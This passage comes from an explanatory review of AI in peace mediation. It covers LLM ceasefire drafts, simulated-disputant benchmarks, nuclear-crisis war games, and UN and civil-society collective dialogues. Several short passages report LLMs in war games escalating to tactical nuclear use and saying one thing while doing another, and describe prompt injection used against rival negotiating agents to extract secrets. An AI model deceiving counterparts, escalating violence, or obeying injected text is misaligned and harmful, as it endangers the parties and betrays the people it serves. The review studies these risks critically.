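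The researchers ordered their questions deliberately. They first asked what past agreements had in common, then what the articles said about Ukraine and what might block a deal. Finally, they asked for three drafts, ranging from minimal to ambitious.

The minimal draft called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of Russian forces, with no security guarantees and nothing on the competing claims to territory. Russia would have to give up the territory it took by force and would get almost nothing in return, so the draft probably lies outside the bargaining range in Fearon's model. The moderate draft added a buffer zone, international monitoring, a nonaggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality. In the ambitious draft, Ukraine and Russia promised to defend each other if attacked.

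CSIS recognized that Ukraine and its supporters would dislike a military alliance with Russia, and asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests. In the new draft, Ukraine stayed nonaligned but could join NATO later. The researchers say it is unclear how these two provisions fit together. Earlier drafts had also been inconsistent about territory until the researchers reworded their requests.

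CSIS compared the LLM's answers with research on how wars end and with the issues that came up in talks in Munich and Saudi Arabia. The match with the talks is weak evidence, because the LLM had just drawn on 79 articles about the same issues. No one estimated what either government would accept during the procedure, and CSIS did not check the drafts against later events. It recommends that diplomats and military leaders check whether any draft is feasible.

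A program that did rate acceptability would need to be tested the way weather forecasts are. If it gives many clauses a 70% chance of acceptance by Russia, Russia should accept about 70% of them. Researchers can't reliably run this test on past wars, because an LLM has probably read how they ended. They would have to record ratings during ongoing talks and wait for the outcomes, and they would need many clauses from many negotiations to judge whether the percentages were accurate.

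CSIS suggests using such drafts to serve American, Ukrainian and European interests and to anticipate Russian counteroffers, which is proper work for an adviser. A mediator could use the same software to look for terms that both governments prefer to fighting, but Russia would have little reason to trust it. The revised draft shows how easily the user's instructions can tilt the result, and Russia couldn't see those instructions.

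### Quarrels with simulated disputants

Researchers testing LLMs as mediators need disputants, and other LLMs are the cheapest available. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, started by collecting 737 hostile Reddit threads on subjects from video games to religion. They had twelve LLMs judge what had gone wrong in each thread and write a message to calm it.

Another LLM then graded each response from 1 to 10 against a checklist for that thread, which three other models had proposed and human annotators had corrected. The averages ranged only from 7.81 to 8.41. GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, both got 8.21. The more likely explanation seems to be that the grader gave a high score to any polite and relevant response, in which case the scores would not distinguish an excellent mediator either. Another possibility is that calming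 a quarrel on Reddit is so easy that model size hardly matters.

Li and colleagues tested the messages by having a small LLM continue the threads as the angry users. They conclude that mediation made the users less toxic but barely less argumentative. However, their table gives toxicity only for threads with a mediator, ranging from 25.4 to 39.9 across six small models. Without figures for the same threads with no mediator, readers can compare the mediators but can't tell how much any of them helped.

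Their comparison with messages written by human mediators is more useful. The LLMs wrote much longer, harder-to-read messages and asked fewer questions. The models in IFIT's test also tended to explain when they should have asked questions.

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied quarrels between people from different cultures, such as a Cypriot and a Singaporean who disagree about what makes a good neighbor. GPT-4o-mini wrote all 1,661 dialogues by playing two people with opposing values, who chatted about neutral topics until a hidden instruction told them to disagree.

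Lee and colleagues first had six LLMs read ten-turn dialogues and name the turn at which a mediator should speak. The models were right between 11.3% and 35.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among the six possible answers. Most chose an early turn regardless of what the speakers were saying, and asking the models to reason step by step made five of the six perform worse. All six are older models, the largest being Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, so the newest models may do better.

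After training on dialogues of the same kind, three of the smaller models identified the right turn to step in at least 91.8% of the time. A model can therefore learn timing, at least when a hidden instruction starts the quarrel at a definite moment. Real quarrels often build over years, and two experienced mediators might disagree about when to intervene.

The second test measured whether the mediator's words had any effect. After every turn, a judge LLM rated the speaker on a six-step scale of attitudes toward other cultures, from not noticing differences to being at home in several cultures. The score is roughly how many steps the speaker has moved up, averaged over the rest of the conversation. Someone who moves up two steps at once and stays there scores about 2, and someone who slips back halfway through scores about 1. Without special guidance, the six models moved speakers up an average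 of 0.68 to 1.44 steps.

Lee and colleagues found that a model can get a higher score on this measure by interrupting too early. When a model did so, the program continued the conversation without the hidden instruction to disagree, so the quarrel never started and the speakers stayed friendly. The model Gemma 2 scored 0.99 when it spoke too soon and 0.66 when it spoke at the right time. The researchers corrected for this by comparing only well-timed messages. Without that correction, they might have concluded that training had made two of their models worse mediators.

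### What one model's judgment of another can show

An LLM grader works well for simple checks at scale, such as counting how many of 10,000 messages blame one side or contain no question. For anything subtler, researchers have to show that its ratings match human ratings. Lee and colleagues did this for their scale and report strong agreement. But even when people and the grader agree that a speaker sounds more tolerant, that may not predict what he would do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker who sounds accepting may only be saving face or avoiding an argument.

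Simulated disputants are a bigger problem than automatic graders. Companies train LLMs to be helpful and agreeable, so a simulated enemy may calm down after a few kind words when a real one would not. A simulated enemy also has not lost relatives, has no followers who might depose it, and has no army that might be stronger next year.

Researchers can check how lifelike simulated disputants are by comparing them with people in the same dispute. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) designed such a comparison in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, giving each LLM a personality profile to follow. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to whether personality affects an LLM's behavior in a dispute as it affects a person's, which the paper describes as still unclear. Until researchers settle that, failing a simulation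 is stronger evidence about a mediator than passing one. A mediator that can't tell when a simulated quarrel has started isn't ready for real disputes, but calming two copies of GPT-4o-mini shows only that it is worth testing with people.

### LLMs in command of countries

Crisis war games test LLMs under pressures that the simulated quarrels leave out. Pozniak and Sania found 12 papers, but only five evaluate AI directly on real foreign policy problems, and two of those five use war games.

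In the first, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had LLMs run eight imaginary countries, which could do anything from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. All five LLMs they tested, including GPT-4, escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to drift into arms races, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. Those models are now far out of date.

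The second, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compares the models with people, which the first does not. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and LLMs simulated teams in the same crisis. The experts and the LLMs made broadly similar choices, but the LLMs could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on particular actions.

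Newer models have not been more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes announced one thing and did another. They reduced the violence at most, and none chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly.

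The 95% figure is weak evidence of how likely a government with an AI adviser is to start a nuclear war, because Payne designed the game around a nuclear crisis and a model playing a leader loses nothing in a simulated attack. Small changes in the rules also affected the results. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. It would help to know how often human players use nuclear weapons in the same game.

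Still, the result matters for governments that ask an LLM for options in a crisis, because the same kind of model never recommended backing down when it played a leader. It is only indirect evidence about mediation, since no player in these games had the job of helping both sides.

Researchers could easily add an LLM mediator to Payne's game. The leaders in the game hide their intentions and break their word, so it contains versions of the two main obstacles in Fearon's theory, private information and commitment problems. The mediator could hear each leader in private in half of the games and be left out of the rest. If it cut the share of games with nuclear use from 95% to 80%, researchers would need about 75 games of each kind to detect the difference reliably. The test would take some computer time and put nobody at risk. A good result would not carry over to human leaders, but a mediator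 that made things worse among models would be a poor candidate for more serious use.

An AI mediator would also face the danger of prompt injection, which means slipping text into a message in the hope that an LLM will obey it as an instruction. *Advancing AI Negotiations*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, reports on tournaments in which LLM agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, following instructions written by people invited to take part. Agents with a warm manner did better on every main measure, much as theories of human negotiation would predict, but some entrants also used prompt injection against the other side's LLM. An LLM that mediates in caucus holds both parties' secrets, and either party could try prompt injection to make it reveal the other's limits.

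### What a valid test would require

Pozniak and Sania give three reasons why foreign policy is unusually hard to test. A negotiator's possible moves are unlimited, and even the rules are open to negotiation. Governments often hide the truth. The parties also disagree about what success would be. Most existing tests simplify the problem by scoring a price or a win. They seldom measure how long an agreement would last or whether the parties came to trust each other during the negotiation.

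They recommend testing small tasks instead, each with a card that describes the scenario, its misleading signals, and how much uncertainty a good answer should express. The card would also specify the roles of the model and the responsible human, and which parts of the result researchers can score directly, which need expert judgment, and which nobody can settle. Researchers would then compare people working alone, the model working alone, and the two together.

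Checking a draft ceasefire could be one such task. Lawyers could plant an ambiguity in each of 40 drafts, such as an order for forces to return to "their positions" that doesn't say on what date they held those positions. Researchers could then count how many of the ambiguities the AI finds and how many false alarms it raises, but experts would have to judge which ambiguities are dangerous. The test would not show whether a clearer clause would have kept the peace. The lawyers could also write some drafts as one side's negotiators would, hiding the ambiguity on purpose, because a real party may want a loophole.

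Even then, researchers would have to repeat the test with new drafts, because companies update their models and published test questions end up in training data. Pozniak and Sania also worry about many governments relying on the same few suppliers. If both parties and the mediator use the same model, all three may miss the same ambiguity, and testing one user at a time won't reveal this.

Secrecy makes this testing harder. Records of actual negotiations are the best material for realistic tests, but they are also what governments are least willing to share. Governments may also have run tests that outsiders can't see, as Pozniak and Sania concede, so there may be more work in the field than the public record shows. Publishing everything would also be risky, since a list of tricks that fool an AI mediator would help anyone who wanted to fool one. For the most sensitive tests, Pozniak and Sania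 suggest secure facilities or expert panels instead of open publication.

Some critics would object to any scoring of foreign policy, because a score hides a political choice. Pozniak and Sania accept this objection to ranking models by general diplomatic skill, and defend only tests of limited tasks under human supervision. The objection is especially strong for mediation, because one side may want a ceasefire this week while the other wants to settle the border first. A test could at least report separately how each party's own experts rated the terms, which would make it easy to spot a mediator that looked good only to one side.

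## AI-supported dialogues in Israel-Palestine, Libya, Yemen and Sudan

Some practitioners have used AI with people living through a war. Their usual method is the collective dialogue, an online exchange in which many people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. The United Nations (UN) has run more than 60 of these since 2020, according to *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025). The participants have far more at stake than students role-playing as roommates. But the organizers wanted to help a peace process and did not run controlled experiments, so the most useful evidence is about who took part, who received the results, and whether anyone with power over the war acted on them.

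### Three separate dialogues and a joint one

The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of Israeli and Palestinian civil society organizations, ran the best-documented of these dialogues between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. It worked with Remesh, the company whose platform the UN also uses. Konya works for Remesh and one of his co-authors works for ALLMEP, so the published account comes from people with a stake in the method.

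ALLMEP invited peacebuilders from its member organizations. The organizers divided them into three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not feel represented by either of the other groups. Each side held its own dialogue before the joint one, so that the others could judge from its results whether it was worth talking to. The organizers asked the Israeli Jews to go first, without that reassurance, because Israelis hold more power in the conflict.

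At least 70 people took part in the first dialogue, 28 in the second and 13 in the third. About 138 joined the final one, although Konya and colleagues reported about 120 in an earlier version of the paper. Participants were anonymous, so the exact number of individuals is unknown.

Each dialogue followed the same steps.

1. Participants met on a video call and then moved to a text platform, where they answered questions that representatives of all sides had approved. They also voted on a sample of other people's answers. Anyone who missed the live session had a few days to catch up.
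2. Software predicted how each person would have voted on the answers they had not seen. It then picked out the answers that seemed to have support on every side.
3. An LLM from OpenAI's GPT-4 series listed the separate ideas in those answers and wrote a clear version of each, keeping the participants' own words where it could. Native speakers and representatives of all sides corrected the drafts.
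4. Participants rated their agreement with each finished statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements.

Only participants' real votes counted in the last step, so they could still reject a statement if the LLM had distorted someone's meaning or the software had predicted votes badly. However, they could not bring back a good idea that the software had wrongly dropped in step 2, because it was not in the final vote.

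The joint dialogue ran in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English, and Google Translate translated each answer into the other two languages as it came in. The organizers told participants about this and asked them to write simply. In earlier blind tests of different instructions for the LLM, native speakers always preferred the statements it wrote from instructions and examples in their own language. According to Konya and colleagues, drafting can take months but took a few hours with the LLM, which made four rounds possible in one spring and summer.

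### Ranking statements by their weakest support

The software chose answers in step 2 by bridging-based ranking, which means ordering statements by how well they are received across groups that usually disagree. The simplest version uses max-min agreement. For each statement, the program works out the share of each group that agrees and keeps only the lowest share:

max-min agreement = min(a₁, a₂, a₃),

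where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the shares of the three groups. It then puts the statement with the highest minimum first.

Suppose that 100 people vote on two statements, and that 70 of them are Israeli Jews, 20 are Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 10 are Palestinian citizens of Israel. (The figures are invented.)

| Statement | Israeli Jews | West Bank and Gaza | Palestinian citizens | Everyone | Max-min |
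|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 63 of 70 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 77% | 40% |
| Q | 49 of 70 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72% | 70% |

P wins an ordinary vote because the largest group likes it, but Q wins on max-min agreement because its lowest support in any group is 70%, compared with 40% for P. If another thousand Israeli Jews joined and voted in the same proportions, P's overall support would rise to nearly 90%, but its max-min agreement would still be 40%.

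This is Rawls's rule from the early Habermas Machine, applied to groups instead of individuals. Q could win even though 28 people out of 100 reject it. The measure is also sensitive to small groups, since one vote in a group of 13 moves the result by almost 8 percentage points.

That sensitivity gets worse if the organizers also want support from every age group, both sexes, and religious and secular people. A single wrong prediction about one small subgroup can then sink a good statement. Konya and colleagues therefore added a second test, borrowed from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that attaches context to posts. It fits a formula to all the votes:

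vote ≈ m + p + s + x × y.

A vote is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. The number m reflects how readily people agree with statements in general, p how readily this person does, and s how much the statement appeals to people regardless of their side. The last term is the product of x, the person's position on the main division among the voters, and y, the statement's position on it. It raises the predicted vote when both lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions.

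A bridging statement has a high s and a y close to 0. The researchers measured how far each statement was from the ideal point, s = 2 and y = 0. A popular but slanted statement with s = 0.9 and y = 0.8 is 1.36 away, while a less popular, unslanted statement with s = 0.7 and y = 0 is 1.30 away, so the second ranks higher. The researchers gave the LLM the statements that passed either test.

### What the peacebuilders agreed on

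Konya and colleagues published ten statements from the joint dialogue, all with at least 84% agreement on each side. Five were demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement: an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, an international fund to prepare for a long-term solution, a coalition to help rebuild Gaza, a place for civil society in peace talks, and recognition of both sides' trauma.

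The ceasefire and hostage demand ranked far ahead of the others. A demand earned one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third of a point for each third, and so on. The ceasefire and hostage demand averaged 0.88 points. No other demand averaged more than 0.33, which is about what a demand would get if everyone ranked it third.

The other five statements were messages to people in the region. The one recognizing both peoples' right to self-determination had the most support, at 96%. The lowest support was 84%, but the two versions of the paper give this figure for different statements. In the published version, it is for the call to pressure governments to stop fighting and negotiate, while in the earlier version it is for the demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements. It matters which is correct because the latter is much more contentious in Israel.

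For comparison, Konya and colleagues note that the recommendations of citizens' assemblies usually have 60% to 95% support. But organizers generally draw assembly members by lot, while all the participants here already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this difference and warn that the results don't represent the Israeli or Palestinian public.

The software had also selected the answers most likely to please every side, so if it worked, those answers would score highly in the final vote. The high scores show that these peacebuilders had common ground and that the method could find it, but not that the dialogue brought anyone closer together. Unlike the Habermas Machine's researchers, Konya and colleagues report no comparison of views before and after the dialogue, and they had no control group, so nobody can tell whether an ordinary workshop would have done as well.

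The joint dialogue covered other topics, but they published only statements meant for the outside world and findings that had helped the process, and gave no figures for individual sides. They feared that someone might use the disagreements to stir up more division. This is a sensible precaution during a war, but it means outsiders can't count the statements that failed.

Konya and colleagues also worry that searching for agreement favors bland statements, which also happened on the Habermolt website. The top demand is more concrete than most, but it avoids the questions that delayed the actual negotiations in 2024, such as whether a ceasefire would be permanent and how many Palestinian prisoners Israel would free in return for the hostages.

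### Red lines, and the difference between justifying and explaining

The separate dialogues showed that Israeli Jews had already ruled out something Palestinians said they would not accept. This finding may be more useful to other mediators than the joint statements. The organizers asked each side for two kinds of red line: acts it would not accept from the other side and acts it would not commit itself. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had already said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

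Konya and colleagues found a related promise for each of the top three red lines on both sides. They believe that sharing these promises restored some trust and helped make the joint dialogue possible. The Israelis had listed their promises before the Palestinian dialogue began, so these are more convincing than concessions offered in reply.

Some of the matches are loose, and the researchers caution that related red lines are not necessarily equivalent. One of the top Palestinian red lines was supporting the war in Gaza and regarding the Israeli army as moral. The related Israeli red line was harming Palestinian civilians. An Israeli could sincerely oppose harming civilians and still support the army, so the two sides had not agreed on this point.

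One Israeli red line almost blocked the conversation. The Israeli Jews would not accept any justification of the attack of October 7, 2023, in which fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed the results, some worried that the red line would also stop people from talking about why the attack happened. The group agreed that people could explain what caused the attack, as long as they did not justify it by claiming that it was morally right.

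Participants could then introduce a difficult point by saying that they wanted to explain something, not justify it. This wording lets a Palestinian talk about the years before the attack, or an Israeli about the fears behind the war, without appearing to defend the killing. A speaker can still present a justification as an explanation, but the wording gives listeners a way to object. The software showed the people in the review meeting the red line, and they worked out this approach by talking to one another.

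### AI Pulse and the wider public

ALLMEP has continued the project as AI Pulse. Its page for the project lists a dialogue and follow-up poll in June 2025 with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders, shortly before international meetings on a two-state solution. The project also began to study representative samples of the public, asking Israelis about security in April 2025 and about normal relations with the region in May. A study in September covered Israelis, Palestinians and Americans.

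ALLMEP reports that the September study found strong public support for diplomacy, especially for a regional agreement that includes a Palestinian state, and far less support for annexation or a longer conflict. This is hard to reconcile with Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026), which found that only 29% of Jewish Israelis supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority in July 2026.

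The two surveys asked different questions, ten months apart, so both results could be right. A regional agreement would also offer Israelis normal relations with Arab states, which talks with the Palestinian Authority alone would not. If that explains the gap, a larger package could win support from people who reject its hardest part, much as Dana and Eli did better by trading quiet hours for guests. Still, 29% is far below the 84% or more of peacebuilders on each side who wanted to press their governments to negotiate.

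In the public studies, Israelis and Palestinians do not yet talk to each other, and ALLMEP still describes a cross-border dialogue among ordinary people as a goal. Konya and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to the fact that many Palestinians can't move freely or get online, and some fear surveillance. The West Bank and Gaza also had no representative online panel, though the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) mentions a plan to start the first one in June 2025.

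ALLMEP turned the five demands of 2024 into a joint letter for its lobbying. Its summary links the demands to a promise by the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, to involve civil society in their diplomacy. But ALLMEP describes the letter as building on that promise, so the letter can't have caused it. ALLMEP's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders with helping to shape diplomatic efforts around the world. This is the network's own assessment, and because its more than 180 member organizations lobby in various ways, it would be very hard to isolate the effect of the dialogues.

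### Yemen: a message to the mediator

The UN's first use of the Remesh platform in an active mediation was in Yemen. On June 8 and 9, 2020, the office of its special envoy, Martin Griffiths (OSESGY), held three hours of online discussion with more than 500 Yemenis. According to the office's statement, *UN Special Envoy’s office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020), 57% of the participants lived in Yemen and about a third were women. Most worked with civil society organizations, and the UN had found them through Yemeni and international partners.

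The participants agreed on specific measures as well as the general goal of peace. While 85% called the resumption of peace talks important and urgent, 99% said the same about paying civil servants, many of whom had gone without salaries during the war. Nearly all (95%) thought that Yemen could not respond effectively to the coronavirus without a nationwide ceasefire.

Griffiths was the consultation's main recipient. He acknowledged that it was limited in reach and representation, and said his office would use such contacts to inform its proposals to the warring parties. Five months later, those parties had still not agreed on his draft declaration, which included a nationwide ceasefire. Scoop's *UN Envoy Urges Yemen’s Warring Parties To Place ‘a Firm Bet’* reports him saying that the same difficulties kept coming back in the talks, particularly over economic and humanitarian measures.

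So the negotiations stalled on the kind of issue that had united the participants. Everyone can want teachers to be paid while two armed authorities fight over the revenue that would pay them. The consultation gave Griffiths good evidence of what people wanted, but it gave neither authority a reason to give up that revenue.

Two participants describe the event in OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, thought people spoke freely because they were anonymous, but his internet connection was so slow that he had to keep refreshing the page. Muna Luqman, who founded an aid organization, liked the event but could not answer most of the open questions before the next one appeared. Some Israeli and Palestinian participants in 2024 also found the live sessions too fast, and a few wanted to see one another's faces. Open answers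 are the main advantage of a collective dialogue over a poll, so the speed is a serious flaw, but organizers can easily fix it by leaving the questions open for a few days, as ALLMEP did.

Luqman's larger complaint was that the official process was designed for an agreement between two parties and excluded almost everyone else. A consultation gives excluded people a way to be heard, but only the same two parties negotiate.

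### Libya: results that reached the negotiators

In Libya, the results clearly reached the negotiators. In January 2021 Stephanie Williams, the acting head of the UN mission there, held an online dialogue with 1,000 Libyans, most of them inside the country. According to the mission's statement, *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (UNSMIL, 2021), 76% of participants wanted national elections on December 24 of that year, and 69% wanted a single interim government until then. All of them supported the ceasefire that the warring sides had signed in October 2020.

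*Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) reports that Williams took the findings of such dialogues to the negotiating parties and briefed the UN Security Council on them. The UN also published the results to put pressure on the formal talks. Wählisch and Kufus draw on their own experience as UN practitioners, so they are well informed but not independent.

It is much less clear whether anyone acted on the findings. The January dialogue came too late to affect the ceasefire, though Konya and colleagues mention that Williams also ran dialogues during the ceasefire negotiations. Libyan delegates had already chosen the election date in November 2020. They selected a unified interim government a few weeks after the January dialogue, but an advisory committee had been working on how to choose it since before the dialogue. The public's answers may have encouraged delegates to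 complete the selection, but neither UNSMIL nor Wählisch and Kufus name a negotiator who changed position because of them.

Global Issues' *Libya's political process regains momentum, but window for action is narrowing* (2026) reports that the authorities then postponed the elections indefinitely and that the split between the western and eastern governments deepened. The support of 76% of participants could not make leaders hold a vote that might remove them from office. In Fearon's theory, this is a commitment problem, which the information from the dialogue did not solve.

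The UN mission has since made online consultation a more regular part of its work. Between December 2025 and June 2026, about 120 Libyans met in what it calls the Structured Dialogue. UNSMIL's *Libyan people define priority issues for Libya’s Structured Dialogue* describes how a survey of more than 1,000 people helped the members decide which issues to take up. UNSMIL's *Structured Dialogue drew on ideas from thousands of Libyans* reports that nearly 6,000 people answered a second survey. The first survey is the clearest documented case of participants' answers influencing a later decision, but the decision was about an agenda, and online surveys need little or no AI. Three members later explained at a public discussion that Libya's leaders would have to carry out the recommendations, because neither the members nor the UN mission could.

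### Sudan: a large consultation outside the warring parties

The consultation in Sudan was the largest of the four and the furthest removed from the combatants. The war began in April 2023 between the army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces. Taqaddum (also spelled Tagadom) belonged to neither side. Chatham House's *A strong civilian coalition is vital to avert Sudan's disintegration* (2024) describes it as the largest coalition of Sudanese civil society groups and politicians. Nearly 600 people from all 18 states attended its founding conference in May 2024, although some invitees were arrested in army-controlled areas.

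More than 6,500 Sudanese, some of them living abroad, contributed to the Tagadom process through two online platforms, Pol.is and Mersal. This figure comes from *A new kind of peacemaker*, the University of Birmingham's summary of a talk by Allan Cheboi of Build Up, which develops digital tools for peacebuilding. The summary calls the participants co-creators of the outcomes, but it does not list the outcomes or name anyone who acted on them. The outcomes would naturally have gone to a civilian coalition, which could not order either army to stop fighting.

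Build Up has kept Mersal going. It works through a chatbot on WhatsApp, which suits a country with poor internet connections. Its more than 9,000 subscribers can vote on statements in Pol.is and add their own. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. ALLMEP's organizers had named the sides in advance, but Pol.is forms its groups from the votes, so it can reveal divisions nobody expected. However, the groups may be the young and the old, for example, rather than supporters of the two armies, in which case agreement between them would reveal little about the war.

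After consultations in August and October 2025, Build Up ran another for an international ministerial meeting on Sudan in Berlin, working with the offices of the UN and European Union envoys. Build Up's *Mersal Consultation Report* (2026) was therefore meant for diplomats working directly on the war. This offered a more direct way to reach people in power than Tagadom did, but it reaches governments outside Sudan first.

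There is no documented case in any of the four countries of a military commander or a warring party's negotiator changing course because of a dialogue. Such influence might have left no public record, since negotiators seldom admit that a survey influenced them. The dialogues may also help more slowly if they bring civil society into peace talks, and historians have studied whether its presence makes agreements last.

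### Equal votes and unequal power

Some critics doubt that a neutral procedure is fair when one side is much stronger. Claire Wilmot argues in *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2024) that war is fundamentally a problem of power and politics, although AI may help with some technical parts of it. Wählisch and Kufus also warn that digital dialogues can reinforce existing inequalities. A procedure that treats an occupying power and an occupied people alike may make their conflict look like a misunderstanding between equals.

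The Israeli-Palestinian results show signs of this. According to ALLMEP's summary, Jewish Israelis emphasized relationships and trauma more, while Palestinians emphasized justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. The demands to world leaders include recognition of trauma but don't mention the occupation, which appears only in the messages to people in the region, even though governments have more power to end it than residents do. This may be an accident, since the two lists came from different questions, but it is the kind of result the critics would predict.

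Equal weighting answers one part of the objection. Max-min agreement depends on percentages within each group, so a side gains nothing by bringing more people. Konya and colleagues also weighted the three groups equally in the rankings, by averaging their results. But each side's weight then depends on how the organizers define the groups. The two Palestinian groups together had two thirds of the weight; if the organizers had recognized only Israelis and Palestinians, each would have had half. Max-min agreement doesn't add groups together in this way, but each additional group is another that can block a statement.

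The power to block statements is more useful to the side that benefits from the present situation. If 95% of Palestinians and 30% of Israelis want Israeli soldiers to leave a town, a statement calling for this scores 30% and drops out. A statement that the soldiers should stay might score 5% and drop out too, but the soldiers would still be in the town. The demand to end the occupation, which at least 84% of the Israeli Jewish peacebuilders supported, didn't drop out, but it probably would with a representative sample of Israelis.

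A defender could reply that real negotiations work the same way. Israel would have to accept any agreement on the soldiers, so a method that ignored its objections would produce statements nobody could carry out. This reply makes sense for a mediator predicting which terms could pass, but is less convincing for an organization that presents the result as what both peoples want, because a list of shared statements leaves out whatever the weaker side wanted most and could not get.

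Equal votes also can't correct for the unequal data that AI tools learn from. When Steinert and Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 about Israeli airstrikes, it reported 34% fewer casualties in Hebrew than in Arabic (cited in Wählisch and Kufus). Wilmot describes an Israeli start-up, Project Didi, that looks for signs in the news that both publics are ready for a deal. When she wrote, the start-up was not yet using its Palestinian model, partly because LLMs worked better in Hebrew and partly because the model had less Palestinian news to learn from. ALLMEP's reviewers and final vote offered some protection against such bias, but a tool that reads the news and advises a mediator directly would have neither.

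Organizers could answer more of the objection by publishing each side's top priorities alongside the shared ones. ALLMEP did some of this in its summary, which described the different priorities of Israelis and Palestinians, but the joint letter to world leaders contained only the shared demands.

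## What mediators report and how governments use AI in negotiations

Mediators and diplomats work much closer to the people who decide on war than participants in a public dialogue do, and some already use AI, so far mostly for reading, drafting and preparing. The AI also tends to advise only one side, and better advice might make it easier for a government to make peace or to drive a hard bargain.

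### What mediators find hardest

CSIS and the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, held a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report that mediators feel the most pressure from the number and variety of actors in a conflict and from fragmented information. A civil war may involve a government, several militias and their foreign backers. A mediator's small team has to work out from contradictory reports who can speak for whom.

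The report describes uses for AI at every stage of a negotiation. AI could summarize information and explore scenarios, such as what a militia might do if a ceasefire left it out. These uses would help most before the talks, and translation would help during them. After an agreement, AI could help monitor whether the parties keep it, which is the only one of these uses that bears directly on commitment problems.

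The participants' main concerns were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. A commander who learns that his private remarks have gone into a chatbot may stop confiding in the mediator. A summary that turns "we might consider withdrawing" into "we will withdraw" could mislead the mediator, who might then repeat the error to the other side. Atalan and colleagues conclude that mediators should stay in control and that AI should support their judgment. They recommend training, tests designed for mediation, and a small pilot of a scenario simulator.

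These views may not be typical of mediators. Some of the 45 participants were technologists, and mediators who dislike AI may not attend a workshop about it. Even with a random sample of 45 mediators, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. CSIS also builds such tools, so it has an interest in recommending a pilot. A workshop can uncover problems that its organizers had not thought of, but it can't show how many mediators share those concerns. The concern about confidentiality is the most convincing, because negotiators for aid organizations also raised it in separate interviews.

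### Negotiators for aid organizations

Humanitarian negotiators bargain with armed groups and local officials for access to people who need help. They represent their own organizations, so an AI that helps them prepare is an adviser, not a mediator. For *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 of the 35 negotiators who had answered a survey.

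The researchers also had GPT-4 fill in templates that these negotiators use to plan. Suppose an aid organization wants to send trucks to a hospital in territory held by a militia. In one template, the Island of Agreement, the negotiator lists the facts and principles that both sides accept, such as that the hospital has no insulin, and those they dispute, such as whether the militia may search the trucks. In another, the Iceberg, she works out the reasons and motives behind the militia's stated position. For example, the commander may be refusing access because he fears that drivers will report where his men are.

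GPT-4 filled in the templates in seconds, while negotiators can take days. Its answers were similar each time, and on average they scored 0.92 to 0.93 out of 1 for similarity to practitioners' answers. Ma and colleagues take these results as evidence of accuracy, but the evidence is weak. They compared GPT-4 with practitioners on only one case, and two texts about the same hospital will score high even if one of them gets the militia's main demand wrong. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake thirty times in a row.

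In the interviews, negotiators wanted help reading long documents and thinking of alternatives. They worried about confidentiality, about models inventing facts or showing a Western bias, and about losing the habit of doing their own analysis. Some also wondered how the governments and organizations that gave them their mandates would react to their use of AI.

In a later study, *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, the same group (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) worked with 32 negotiators and interviewed 14. The 14 apparently include many of the original 13 interviewees, since several quotations appear in both papers. The agreement between the two sets of interviews is therefore not independent confirmation.

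The other 18 each spent about 20 minutes planning a negotiation with ChatGPT and another 20 on a different case with a program the researchers had built. The program prompted them for each side's red line (a concession that would violate its principles or carry unacceptable risk) and bottom line (the point at which it would walk away). It then displayed possible outcomes between these limits, roughly the bargaining range, and listed the risks each outcome posed to field staff, local people and others.

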